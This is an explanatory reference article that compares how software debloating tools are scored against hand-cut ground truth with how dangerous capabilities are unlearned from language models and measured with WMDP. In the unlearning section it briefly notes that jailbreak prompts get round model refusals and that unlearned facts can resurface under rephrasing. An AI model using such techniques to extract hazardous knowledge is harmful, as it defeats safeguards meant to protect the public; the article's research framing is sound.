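# Measuring false removals and false retentions when dangerous capabilities are unlearned from AI models

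## Debloating, unlearning and the two ways removal can go wrong

Software debloating automatically removes code that a given use of a program does not need. Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability and keeps the rest. Both start with a finished product that does more than its owners want. Both can fail by removing something users needed, which is a false removal, or by leaving in something that should have gone, which is a false retention.

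In 2026, debloating researchers counted both errors directly by comparing the output of their tools with programs that people had cut down by hand. Whether anyone could do the same for a dangerous capability in an AI model is a separate question. The comparison between the two fields is original to this reference, and it takes a method from debloating but no evidence about how models behave.

### Debloating a program

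Programs accumulate code that most of their users never run. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to ordinary engineering practice: developers build from reusable modules, which include functions the program never calls, and they add features as a project's scope grows. Some of this code is useless to everyone, but some, such as support for an obsolete image format, is useless to most users and essential to a few. Someone therefore has to specify what the program is for before a tool can remove the code it doesn't need.

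*SoK*, a survey of debloating tools by Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani (2024), lists security, performance and upkeep as the reasons for removing unused code. A smaller program can run faster and is easier to maintain. Unused code can also be a security risk, because an intruder who finds a memory error can chain together short fragments of the program's instructions, known as gadgets, to make it do something its developers never intended. *Combined Static Analysis and Machine Learning Prediction for Application Debloating* (2024) gives these code-reuse attacks as a reason to cut unused code, since doing so shrinks the attack surface, the part of a program that an intruder can exploit.

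The small GNU utility *mkdir*, which creates directories, is enough to show the work involved. Its -m option sets a new directory's permissions, which control who may read, write or enter it. Its -p option also creates any missing parent directories. Suppose a deployment will only ever use -m.

Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, work through this case by hand. When mkdir starts, it reads its options one at a time, and a function returns the number 112 (the character code for "p") when a user has typed -p. The branch for 112 switches on a flag named create_parents. Nobody in this deployment will type -p, and that one statement about what users need allows code to be removed throughout the file. The branch for 112 can go first. Without it the flag always stays off, so every later check of the flag has a known result, and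 the code for the other result can go too. The function make_path then has no callers left, so it is also removed.

Removal should spread to the code that only -p needs, and no further. According to the manual, mkdir reports an error if the directory already exists, unless the user has given -p. The error report therefore depends on -p, the option being removed, but people who use only -m still need the report. Carelessly cutting the code around create_parents would also remove the error report, which would be a false removal. Leaving make_path in the file would be a false retention.

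The statement "keep -m, drop -p" is a specification. Brown and colleagues describe a workflow that nearly all debloating tools share. The user writes a specification and gives it to the tool along with the program. The tool identifies which code belongs to which behaviour, removes or blocks the unwanted code, and returns a modified program for the user to check. An aggressive specification keeps a single feature, as in the mkdir case. A moderate one keeps several core features, and a conservative one removes only a few peripheral ones.

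Tools differ most in how they map the specification to lines of code. Dynamic analysis runs the program on user-supplied test cases for the wanted behaviour and keeps the code those runs use. Some tools record which lines execute. Others delete a piece of code, rerun the tests and keep the deletion if the tests still pass. For mkdir, the tests would create directories with various permissions. If no test tries to create a directory that already exists, or to write to a full disk, the code that handles those failures never runs, so the tool is likely to remove it.

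Static analysis examines the code without running it. A typical tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, and keeps everything that execution might reach. It keeps the code for -p because a user could type -p. Some static tools remove more by writing the intended command line into the program as a constant, so that the compiler can delete whatever the constant makes unreachable. Static analysis still risks false retention, because it keeps any code it cannot show to be unreachable. Dynamic analysis risks false removal when the tests cover too little of the program's behavior. Hybrid tools combine the two approaches.

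### Unlearning a dangerous capability

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey by Lizzo and Heck (2026), describes early work that tried to delete individual training examples so thoroughly that nobody could tell the result from a model retrained without them. Retraining a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) costs too much to repeat for each deletion, so researchers looked for cheaper ways to alter the trained model.

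Researchers later applied unlearning to dangerous capabilities, where the target is instead whole domains of knowledge, such as how to enhance a pathogen or break into a computer network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue for unlearning because the alternatives have weaknesses. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers get round refusals with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks. Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data, but later training can put the information back. If a model had really lost the knowledge, even a successful jailbreak could not extract it. *ConceptGuard* (2026) adds that developers often have little control over what enters a model through web-scale data or training by third parties. It nevertheless treats unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution", because there is evidence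 that current methods may only obscure what they are supposed to remove.

An unlearning method normally uses two datasets. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set helps to preserve or check everything else. In the privacy setting, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way, and defines the ideal outcome as a model trained on the retain set alone, which this report calls a reference model.

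Dangerous capabilities can't be divided that cleanly, and both sets are only samples. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers behind their own test questions. For cybersecurity, they used passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their retain set was Wikitext, a general corpus of Wikipedia articles. A great deal of knowledge, such as ordinary undergraduate virology, lies between a paper on enhancing viruses and an encyclopedia entry on an unrelated subject. Neither set gives the method much guidance on whether to remove that knowledge.

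The oldest family of methods is gradient ascent. Normal training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text y after the prompt x. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which makes the unwanted answers less likely. The loss has no upper limit, and the updates don't shrink once an answer has become improbable, so a run that isn't stopped keeps damaging the model until it outputs gibberish.

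Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization, or NPO, to slow that collapse. For each item in the forget set, training minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (p_new/p_old)^β)

where p_old is the original model's probability for the unwanted answer, p_new is the probability under the model in training, and β is a positive constant. As p_new approaches zero the expression levels off at zero, so an answer that the model has already lost stops pulling on the weights. (As β itself approaches zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent.) Researchers often add a term to either method that rewards good predictions on the retain set.

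*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes NPO, which operates on a model's outputs, from RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which operates on its hidden activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, pick one layer and minimise the sum of two penalties there. On hazardous text, the penalty is the squared distance between the activations and a fixed random direction scaled up by a constant. Minimising it leaves later layers with little they can use. On retain text, the penalty is the squared distance from the original model's activations, multiplied by a weight that sets how much preservation counts relative to removal.

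*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists several other approaches. One is to edit the neurons that hold the unwanted material. Another is to train a copy of the model on that material, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original's weights.

### The WMDP benchmark and the usual report

Researchers need a measure of hazardous knowledge that they can share to tell whether any of this has worked. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants outline how an attacker might proceed in each area, then write questions the attacker would run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Each question has four options, so random guessing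 scores about 25%.

The benchmark is a proxy because a public list of the most dangerous facts would itself help attackers. Its questions instead cover knowledge that is a precursor to the real hazard, a neighbour of it or a component of it, and the team removed anything that its reviewers flagged as sensitive. The questions focus more on attack than on defence, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols could hurt legitimate users. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into an attack. They measured models on all three parts of the benchmark but tried unlearning only on biology and cybersecurity, because they were less sure that the benefit in chemistry would justify the loss of general ability.

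The other half of the test checks general ability, usually with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades a model's answers in multi-turn conversation. In this literature, a successful result is typically one where the WMDP score falls towards 25% and the general scores stay roughly steady.

### How a proxy can miss either error

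Bilal and colleagues list the usual measures of debloating: test suites for correctness, code size for performance, and gadget counts for security. None of these identifies which lines were wrongly removed. If a user steers a dynamic tool with a set of tests and then judges the result with similar tests, the tool can remove an error handler that no test reaches, and the score won't change. Code size can't distinguish a tool that removes all the bloat from one that removes half the bloat and a good deal of working code, if both cut the program in half. Bilal and colleagues therefore first established which code should stay, then counted false removals and false retentions against that record.

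Reporting WMDP and MMLU scores leaves similar gaps. A low WMDP score can hide a false retention, because a model may miss a multiple-choice question and still give the fact when somebody words the request differently. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) identifies the assumption this breaks as central to unlearning research, namely that good results on standard benchmarks mean the targeted knowledge has become inaccessible. A steady MMLU score can hide a false removal just as easily. If a model's accuracy in one of MMLU's 57 subjects, such as virology, dropped from 60% to 25%, which is no better than guessing, an average that weighted the subjects equally would fall by only about 0.6 of a percentage point, and a reader who saw only that average would probably miss the loss.

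Unlearning researchers have their own terms for both problems. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) use "under-forgetting" for target facts that resurface under other phrasings, and "over-forgetting" for damage that spreads to related knowledge. They also note that the facts to remove form a finite list, though people can ask about each one in many ways, while the facts to keep are everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. The choice of test material therefore matters a great deal. In the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find that how researchers construct the target, which data they retain and how they test for recovery all affect the outcomes they report.

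Removal is easier to check in a program than in a model. Once the specification keeps -m and drops -p, two careful programmers can each go through the code, decide which lines to delete, and compare their decisions, and a deleted line is gone. A model has no such lines, and Barez and colleagues explain that its capabilities can arise from many pieces of knowledge in combination, including harmless ones. Much of the knowledge at issue is also dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Their example is detailed information about software vulnerabilities, which security professionals depend on but others could use to do harm, so a list of options to keep or drop cannot settle whether a model should retain it.

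## How debloaters are scored against a hand-made ground truth

Bilal and colleagues had two of their own team debloat each of 11 C programs by hand. They used the hand-debloated versions as the ground truth for what a tool should have kept.

### Cutting a program down by hand

An annotator starts with the program's source code, a list of features to keep, and a set of tests that exercise those features. The annotator runs the tests to record which lines execute, and uses this coverage record only to navigate a file that may be thousands of lines long, not to decide which code to keep. A dynamic debloater takes much the same record and removes the code that isn't in it.

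The annotator starts in the main function, where a C program begins and reads the user's options. They delete the branches for options that the deployment doesn't use, such as the -p branch in mkdir, and any functions that are no longer called. They also keep two tables. One lists the global flags, which are the variables that record which options are on, and the value each must now always have. The other lists the code removed so far.

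In the next phase, the annotator follows the calls outward from main, works out what each function is for, and decides whether to keep each block inside it, such as an if-else or a loop, and each standalone line. The table of flags settles many cases. Bilal and colleagues give the example of *rm*, which deletes files, cut down for use with the options -rf. They had already removed the "verbose" option from main and recorded its flag as 0. The function excise prints a message for each deleted file only if that flag is set. Since the flag is always 0, the message can never appear, and they remove the block that prints it.

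Annotators keep other code if it contributes directly to the wanted feature, supports critical error handling, or helps the feature run efficiently. For code that the tests never reached, they consider how it relates to the code the tests did reach, and whether the program needs it to work correctly or safely. In mkdir, they therefore keep the lines that report "cannot create directory" after the operating system refuses a request, although the tests never trigger a refusal. Annotators check the documentation where the code is unclear, and they repeat both phases several times to catch oversights.

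The rule about error handling strongly affects the scores. Someone who wanted the smallest possible program might accept an mkdir that fails silently, and by that standard deleting error messages would not be a mistake. Bilal and colleagues chose the stricter standard for all 11 programs. That is sensible, since a program that carries on after an error can do damage, but the choice is part of the specification and can't be derived from the code.

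### The 11 programs

Nine of the programs come from ChiselBench, a set of small Unix utilities used in earlier debloating research. Another comes from a public repository of programs for software research, and the web server nginx comes from the evaluation of a debloater called Blade. Each program was already available as a single merged source file, which most of the tools require. The merged files include library code, so even a simple utility like mkdir has several thousand lines.

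| Program | Feature to keep | Lines in original | Lines needed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mkdir | Make a directory with set permissions (-m) | 5,673 | 2,967 (52%) | 0.980 |
| uniq | Filter adjacent duplicate lines | 8,688 | 3,151 (36%) | 0.942 |
| bzip2 | Compress files | 13,208 | 6,199 (47%) | 0.937 |
| sort | Sort alphabetically | 15,594 | 5,730 (37%) | 0.975 |
| rm | Remove files and directories (-rf) | 7,861 | 5,729 (73%) | 0.905 |
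| date | Show the time described by a string (-d) | 10,346 | 7,141 (69%) | 0.920 |
| chown | Change a file's owner | 6,865 | 3,631 (53%) | 0.840 |
| tar | Create an archive (-cf) | 30,824 | 14,173 (46%) | 0.916 |
| nginx | Serve static files over HTTP | 80,357 | 34,956 (44%) | 0.938 |
| gzip | Decompress (-d) | 9,792 | 4,065 (42%) | 0.940 |
| sed | Run a script file (-f) | 20,727 | 19,150 (92%) | 0.912 |

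(The last column gives the agreement between annotators, explained below.)

The original programs total about 210,000 lines, and Bilal and colleagues say the amount of work limited them to 11 programs. They tried to make up for the small number by choosing programs that differ in size, function and security needs.

The specification largely determines how much there is to remove. Sed edits text, and its -f option runs a script that may contain any sed command, so a specification that keeps -f must keep nearly the whole program. Every specification keeps a single feature, which Brown and colleagues would class as aggressive debloating. The ground truth therefore can't show how the tools would handle a milder request, such as removing only one obsolete option.

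### What the annotators' agreement shows

Two of the authors cut down every program independently, then measured how far they agreed with Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Here A_o is the share of items on which they agreed, and A_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

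Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One labelled 30 utterances as statements and the other labelled 40. If each had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the utterances. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, well below the raw agreement of 0.70.

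Correcting for chance agreement matters for a program like sed, because two people who each kept a random 92% of its lines would agree on about 86% of them.

The average kappa across the 11 programs was about 0.93. The lowest was 0.84, on chown, and by a common convention anything above 0.81 counts as almost perfect agreement. If the annotators calculated kappa over lines, and each kept about the share of lines in the table above, they disagreed on roughly 8% of chown's lines (about 550) and roughly 1% of mkdir's (fewer than 60).

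The disagreements were mostly oversights. In chown, one annotator missed a data structure that was no longer used and a repeated declaration left over from merging the source files. Bilal and colleagues report that these were the most frequent kinds of disagreement across the programs. Such code is useless to everyone, so these disagreements weren't about what users need. They conclude that debloating is "largely objective when given specific requirements". They don't explain how they resolved the differences to produce one final version.

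That last condition matters, as an experiment on a much more contentious task shows. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition, and 0.78 in the group given detailed criteria and asked whether the post met them. Since all three groups labeled the same posts, the high agreement came from the detailed instructions.

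The debloating annotators were in a similar position to the group with detailed criteria, since they had a list of features to keep and a method they had helped develop. They first tried the method on mkdir and refined it in weekly meetings with senior authors. That practice may partly explain why mkdir had the highest kappa of the 11.

A kappa of 0.93 is therefore good evidence that two trained people can trace the consequences of "keep -m, drop -p" through thousands of lines and arrive at nearly the same program. Nobody asked the annotators whether a deployment needs only -m, so their agreement is not evidence that it does. Artstein and Poesio warn that agreement "cannot ensure validity", because two observers may share the same prejudice. For instance, both annotators applied the same rule about error handling, so if the rule were wrong, both versions would contain the same mistake and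 kappa would be just as high. With a dangerous capability in an AI model, people are likely to disagree most about what to keep, which was already fixed when the annotators in the debloating study began.

### The two rates

Scoring compares three sets of code units, such as lines or functions: U_base from the original program, U_gt from the hand-cut version that serves as ground truth, and U_d from the tool's output. The minus sign below means "in the left-hand set but not in the right-hand one", and the bars mean "the number of".

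False removal rate = 100 × |U_gt − U_d| / |U_gt|

False retention rate = 100 × |U_d − U_gt| / |U_base − U_gt|

The false removal rate is the share of needed code that the tool removes, and the false retention rate is the share of unneeded code that it keeps. A tool that does nothing has 0% false removal and 100% false retention, and a tool that deletes the whole program has the reverse, so neither rate means much without the other.

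Mkdir has 2,967 needed lines and 2,706 unneeded ones. Chisel, a dynamic tool that deletes pieces of code and reruns the tests, had 67% false removal and 8% false retention, so it removed about 1,988 needed lines and kept about 216 unneeded ones. CovA keeps the lines that the tests execute, then uses static analysis to add related code. It had 9% false removal and 85% false retention, so it removed about 267 needed lines and kept about 2,300 unneeded ones. CovA has a setting for how far to follow a chain of function calls when looking for code to keep. Bilal and colleagues reported the setting with the lowest false removal rate, which helps explain why CovA kept so much.

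Chisel cut mkdir to about 21% of its original length, while the hand-made ground truth kept 52%. Chisel therefore scores better than the ground truth if code size is the only measure.

The formulas treat a program as a set of distinct units, but a C file contains many identical lines, such as those with only a closing bracket. Whether a bracket in the output counts as needed or unneeded depends on how the scorer matches lines between the two files, and Bilal and colleagues don't describe their rule. The effect is probably small compared with a gap between 8% and 85%, but it could matter when two tools have similar scores.

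### Lines for some tools, functions for others

A unit is only useful if the scorer can find it in both the tool's output and the ground truth. Four of the eight tools in the study take and return source code. Their output has recognisable lines, so Bilal and colleagues scored them by line.

Three more tools work on LLVM's intermediate representation, the form a program takes inside a compiler between source code and machine code. These tools rewrite and reorder instructions as they specialise the program for the chosen options, so matching single instructions with the ground truth was infeasible. They are scored function by function instead.

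The remaining tool, RAZOR, works on binaries, the machine code that a computer runs. Scorers can convert a binary back into something like source code, but the result lacks the original function names and often splits one function into fragments. Bilal and colleagues found no reliable way to match the recovered code to the ground truth, so they did not calculate rates for RAZOR and instead examined key parts of its output by hand.

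Error rates counted by function aren't comparable to those counted by line. Suppose a needed function has 100 lines, of which the deployment uses 40. A tool that keeps the whole function makes no error by function but falsely retains 60 lines. A tool that deletes all but the function's name and a few lines also makes no error by function, though it has probably broken the program. A low false removal rate for a compiler-level tool is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate for a source-level tool.

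### Two different scores called F1

Bilal and colleagues combine their two rates into one number, which they call F1:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b), where a = 100 − false removal rate and b = 100 − false retention rate

Here a is the percentage of needed code that the tool kept, and b is the percentage of unneeded code that it removed. The formula is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. A tool that does nothing has a = 100 and b = 0, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

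In most of machine learning, F1 is instead the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the share of needed code that the tool kept, which equals a. Precision is the share of kept code that is needed, which is not the same as b. The debloating version has at least one precedent under another name. *Multiplatform genome-wide identification and modeling of functional human estrogen receptor binding sites*, a 2006 biology paper, uses the harmonic mean of sensitivity (another word for recall) and specificity (the equivalent of b), and cites the usual F-measure as the inspiration.

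The choice of score changes which tool ranks first on mkdir. The table below gives both scores, with two imaginary tools for comparison. The line counts and the usual F1 were calculated for this reference from the published, rounded rates.

| Tool | Needed lines kept (of 2,967) | Unneeded lines kept (of 2,706) | Debloating F1 | Usual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel | 979 | 216 | 49 | 47 |
| CovA | 2,700 | 2,300 | 26 | 68 |
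| A tool that removes nothing | 2,967 | 2,706 | 0 | 69 |
| A tool that deletes lines by coin toss | about 1,484 | about 1,353 | 50 | 51 |

Chisel is ahead by 49 to 26 on the debloating score, and CovA is ahead by 68 to 47 on the usual one. The reason is clearer if the usual F1 is written out in counts:

Usual F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is needed code kept, FP (false positives) is unneeded code kept, and FN (false negatives) is needed code removed. The usual F1 has no term for unneeded code correctly removed, which affects the score only by lowering FP. Chisel removed about 2,490 such lines and CovA only about 406. CovA kept so much needed code that TP dominates its F1. Its precision was 54%, barely above the original program's 52%, and it scored slightly lower on the usual F1 than a tool that removes nothing.

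Statisticians know this weakness well. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) describe a classifier that recognises 90 of 91 sick patients but labels all 9 healthy people sick, and its F1 is still 0.95. They also point out that F1 changes if the positive and negative classes are swapped. If the positive class on mkdir is unneeded code to remove instead of needed code to keep, the same results put Chisel ahead again on the usual F1, by about 69 to 24.

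The usual F1 is also hard to compare across programs. It depends on the mix of classes, while sensitivity and specificity do not, according to *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). In debloating, the mix is the share of the program that the deployment needs, which runs from 36% in uniq to 92% in sed. A tool with CovA's mkdir rates would have a usual F1 of about 53 on uniq and 92 on sed, but a debloating F1 of 26 on both.

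The debloating score is the better choice for this purpose, though its name makes it easy to confuse with F1 figures from other fields. It treats the two kinds of error symmetrically, so a tool with 8% false removal and 67% false retention would get the same 49 as Chisel, although that tool's output would probably work and Chisel's might well not. The score also doesn't measure whether a program works. Deleting lines at random (the coin-toss row) scores 50 on average, one point above Chisel, yet Chisel's output at least passes the tests it was given, while a program missing a random half of its lines would almost certainly not compile.

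Baygin and colleagues also list a measure called informedness, which here is a + b − 100. The tool that does nothing and the coin toss both score 0, CovA scores 6 and Chisel scores 25. Chisel therefore chooses lines better than chance, which isn't clear from the score of 49. But informedness gives the two rates equal weight, and a security team and an ordinary user may not care about them equally. Publishing both rates, as Bilal and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own weights.

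### Deblometer's smaller test cases

Six months earlier, *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (Klauke, Ohlmer et al., 2025) had presented a different kind of hand-made ground truth. Its benchmark, Deblometer, has 59 small test cases written for it in Java, each focused on one of 13 Java features, such as reflection, which lets a program inspect its own parts as it runs. The researchers wrote the unneeded code into each case themselves, so they didn't have to look for it in a large existing program.

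The units are Java classes (templates for objects), methods (the functions attached to them) and fields (the data they hold). For each case, a file lists which units are required and which are bloated. A program reads the debloater's output, lists the units that remain and compares them with the file. The program matches units by name, so Klauke and colleagues turned off the debloaters' options for scrambling names.

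In one case, an abstract class Car declares the methods engine and material but leaves a second class to supply working versions of both. The program calls only engine, which prints the number of pistons. In the ground truth, the piston field and the working engine method are therefore required, and everything to do with material is bloated.

The ground truth also marks Car's own declaration of engine as bloated because it never executes. That label is doubtful, since the compiled program refers to the method through Car's declaration, and deleting the declaration would make the call fail unless the tool also rewrote the call. Three authors had independently checked the ground truth, so the example illustrates how reviewers can agree on a label that may be wrong. It also shows why "never executes" is a poor definition of "unneeded".

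Deblometer reports two measures, with TP, FP and FN defined as above:

Soundness = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Soundness is the share of required units that survive, which equals 100% minus the false removal rate. Precision has no such relation to the false retention rate. In the test cases for annotations, which are labels attached to Java code, a tool called Deptrim kept all 24 required classes and all 4 bloated ones, so its false retention rate is 100% but its precision is 24/28, or 86%. In the reflection cases, another tool, JShrink, removed all 4 bloated methods and all 5 required ones. Its false retention rate is 0%, but its precision is also 0% because no required methods survived to count as true positives.

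Small cases make it easy to trace a failure to a particular language feature, which is hard to do in 80,000 lines of nginx. But with so few units, a single error can change a percentage sharply. The interface cases contain only one required field in total, so a tool that removes it scores 0% soundness instead of 100%. Klauke and colleagues acknowledge that artificial cases may not reflect real software. They publish the number of bloated units that each tool removed, so readers can calculate the false retention rates.

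## What ground truth found that test suites had missed

Scored against the hand-cut programs, debloaters that edit source code removed much of what the deployment needed, while debloaters that work inside the compiler kept most of what it didn't need. The table gives the average rates that Bilal and colleagues report for seven tools. (The eighth, RAZOR, has no rates.)

| Tool | How it chooses what to remove | Unit | Programs | False removal | False retention |
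|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Deletes code, reruns the tests | Line | 11 | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | Deletes code, reruns the tests | Line | 10 | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | Deletes lines that no test executes | Line | 10 | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | As Cov, but adds back related code | Line | 10 | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis of a fixed command line | Function | 10 | 5% | 85% |
| Trimmer | Static analysis of a fixed command line | Function | 8 | 6% | 66% |
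| Occam | Static analysis of a fixed command line | Function | 11 | 0% | 80% |

The source-level tools had tests for the feature they were meant to keep, but Blade and Chisel still removed more than two-thirds of the lines it needed. CovA's extra static analysis roughly halved Cov's false removal rate but more than doubled its false retention rate. The figures for the compiler-level tools are based on whole functions, so they aren't comparable with the line counts. When those tools kept relatively few unneeded functions, those functions tended to be large and contained most of the dead code.

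The averages also cover different programs, which affects the comparisons. Chisel and LMCAS timed out on nginx, and Trimmer timed out on nginx, tar and gzip. Cov deletes text by fixed rules without checking that the result compiles, and its version of nginx produced 1,489 compiler errors, so neither Cov nor CovA has a score there. On the ten programs that all four source-level tools completed, Blade's average false removal is 75%, slightly worse than Chisel's instead of slightly better. On the eight programs that Trimmer completed, Occam's false retention is about 73%, which halves Trimmer's lead over it.

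Bilal and colleagues' headline finding is that dynamic tools remove "up to 94%" of the code they should keep. That figure comes from a single result, for Blade on sed, where Blade removed about 18,000 of the 19,150 lines that the deployment needs. On nginx, Blade's false removal rate was 31%.

The static tools' low averages also mask high false removal on one program, date. LMCAS removed 48% of the functions that date needs, and Trimmer removed 37%. LMCAS removed no needed functions from any other program, so its 5% average comes entirely from date. Bilal and colleagues describe the static tools' false removal as near zero and don't explain these two results.

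### Needed code that the tools cut

To find out what the errors did, Bilal and colleagues went through every difference between each tool's output and the ground truth. They also ran the debloated programs on tests that the tools hadn't been given, and used the crashes, hangs and odd outputs to decide where to look more closely. The tests helped them find the faults, and they used the ground truth to identify which missing or leftover lines had caused them.

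They sorted the faults into seven classes. Earlier studies had reported three: broken program logic, dangerous remnants of removed features, and unpredictable error handling. The four new classes were damage done while the debloater was running, lost coordination between threads, variables that never receive a starting value, and output that doesn't compile.

The tools often wrongly removed error handling. In mkdir, Cov deleted the "cannot create directory" message that the annotators had kept. If a user gives uniq too many file names, the original program prints a usage message and exits. Blade and Chisel removed that exit, so the program continues into code it should never reach and loops forever.

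Blade also removed thread locks from sort. Sort can divide a large job among several threads that add tasks to a shared queue, and a lock ensures that only one thread changes the queue at a time. Without the lock, two threads can corrupt the queue, but only if they reach it at the same moment. The tests still passed, so Blade kept the deletion. It also removed the signal that wakes waiting threads when there is new work, without which they may wait forever.

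Blade's changes to rm made Blade itself crash before it had finished. Every Unix directory contains an entry called "." for itself and another called ".." for its parent. When rm deletes a directory and its contents, it has to skip both entries, or it could delete things outside the directory. Blade removed the lines that skip them and then tested the altered rm. During the tests, rm deleted /bin, which holds the system's basic commands, from the container (an isolated software environment) in which Blade was running.

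The false removal rate doesn't reflect differences in severity like these. Five of the 214 lines that Chisel removed from rm's main function set the program's starting state, including whether it asks before deleting a file, but they count the same as any other five needed lines.

### Unneeded code that the tools half removed

Gzip normally writes a compressed copy of a file and then deletes the original. The specification keeps only decompression, so all the compression code should go. CovA, at a less inclusive setting than the one used for its published scores, removed some of the compression code but kept the part that deletes the original. If someone asks this version to compress a file, it deletes the file without producing a compressed copy.

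The danger came from removing only part of the feature. Leaving it all in would have been safer, though the user would have had a bigger program with a working compressor they didn't need. Removing it all would also have been safe. Under the scoring formulas, every compression line that CovA deleted counts as a correct removal, so its false retention rate improved as the feature became more dangerous. A low false retention rate is therefore reassuring only if the remaining code can't do harm without the deleted code.

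### Whether more tests would have helped

Bilal and colleagues argue that testing can't fix some of these failures. They accept that better tests could reach an error handler that responds to bad input, such as the one in uniq. But they say a handler that depends on the state of the computer is "not a coverage problem that is solvable by writing more tests". Their example is the message in mkdir, which they say takes a failure such as a faulty disk to trigger.

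The example is weaker than the paper suggests. The deleted code reports error 17, which on Linux means the file already exists. A test could trigger it by creating the same directory twice. The tests missed this code because nobody had thought to include that case.

The general problem is overfitting, where a debloated program works on the inputs used to debloat it but fails on similar ones. *Studying and Understanding the Tradeoffs Between Generality and Reduction in Software Debloating* (Xin, Zhang and Orso) describes this as the typical result of focusing only on reduction. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Chisel debloated mkdir using the input "-p foo/bar", and the result could not handle "-p foo/bar/baz" because Chisel had removed the loop that works through the directories in a path.

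Lin and colleagues' own tool, LEADER, improves debloating by adding tests. A language model reads a program's documentation and writes extra tests for the features the user seems to want, judging from the user's own tests. The researchers gave the debloater about a tenth of each program's tests and kept the rest for evaluation. On ten Unix utilities, the debloated programs gave the right output on 63% of the unseen tests without the extra tests and 96% with them. However, the extra tests also reduced the share of code removed from 76% to 54%.

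But the extra tests have to be relevant. CovF, a version of Cov that generates more inputs by random mutation, reached only 61% on the same utilities, compared with 57% for Cov. CovF's programs rarely crashed but often gave the wrong answer.

Tests did much less to prevent security problems. Lin and colleagues built a version of Cov that received every available test, including those reserved for evaluation, which was ten times as many as ordinary Cov received. Its output was correct 98% of the time, and they attribute the other 2% to outputs that depend on the time. A static checker still flagged an average of 386 new vulnerabilities per program across 25 programs, only 13% fewer than the 445 for ordinary Cov.

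Checking the code directly helped more. When LEADER used a static checker to warn about risky deletions, the average number of new vulnerabilities in the utilities fell from 148 to 36. That drop somewhat overstates the improvement, because the same checker both guided the deletions and counted the vulnerabilities. Static checkers also raise many false alarms, so these counts are better for comparing tools than for estimating how many vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

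Ordinary inputs cannot reach some error handlers. In *Fuzzing Error Handling Code using Context-Sensitive Software Fault Injection*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues examined about 6,200 places in nine C applications where a failure can lead to error-handling code. About 42% depended on occasional events, such as running out of memory or losing a network connection. Tests can imitate those events by making chosen function calls fail on purpose, a technique called fault injection. Jiang and colleagues' tool, FIFUZZ, found 50 distinct bugs this way. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) have since developed the technique further in *HuntFUZZ*.

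According to Bilal and colleagues, no existing debloating test suite tries to make the operating system fail. Adding fault injection would expose many of the handlers a debloater now deletes. Their claim therefore holds for tests that only vary the user's input, but is too strong for testing in general.

The lock in sort and the guard in rm need other remedies, because ordinary runs can execute both. A tool such as Cov keeps any line that a test executes, so it would keep the lock if a test used several threads. Blade can still delete the lock, because it checks only whether the tests still pass, and a timing fault may not appear in thousands of runs. The test for rm did expose the missing guard, but it also destroyed the debloater's working environment. Running each test in a separate container and then checking for damage outside the test directory would have made this an ordinary failed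 test.

### Testing the whole program with DIFFER

Brown and colleagues had earlier evaluated debloaters by how the debloated programs behaved, without working out which lines each program needed. They tried 10 tools on 20 programs, from small utilities to nginx and the image editor ImageMagick. Most of their specifications listed several features to keep, but the compiler-based tools could handle only a single command. In 85 of the 200 attempts (42.5%), the debloated program completed a performance test of the features it should have kept. The often-quoted success rate of 22% covers only the ten medium- and high-complexity programs.

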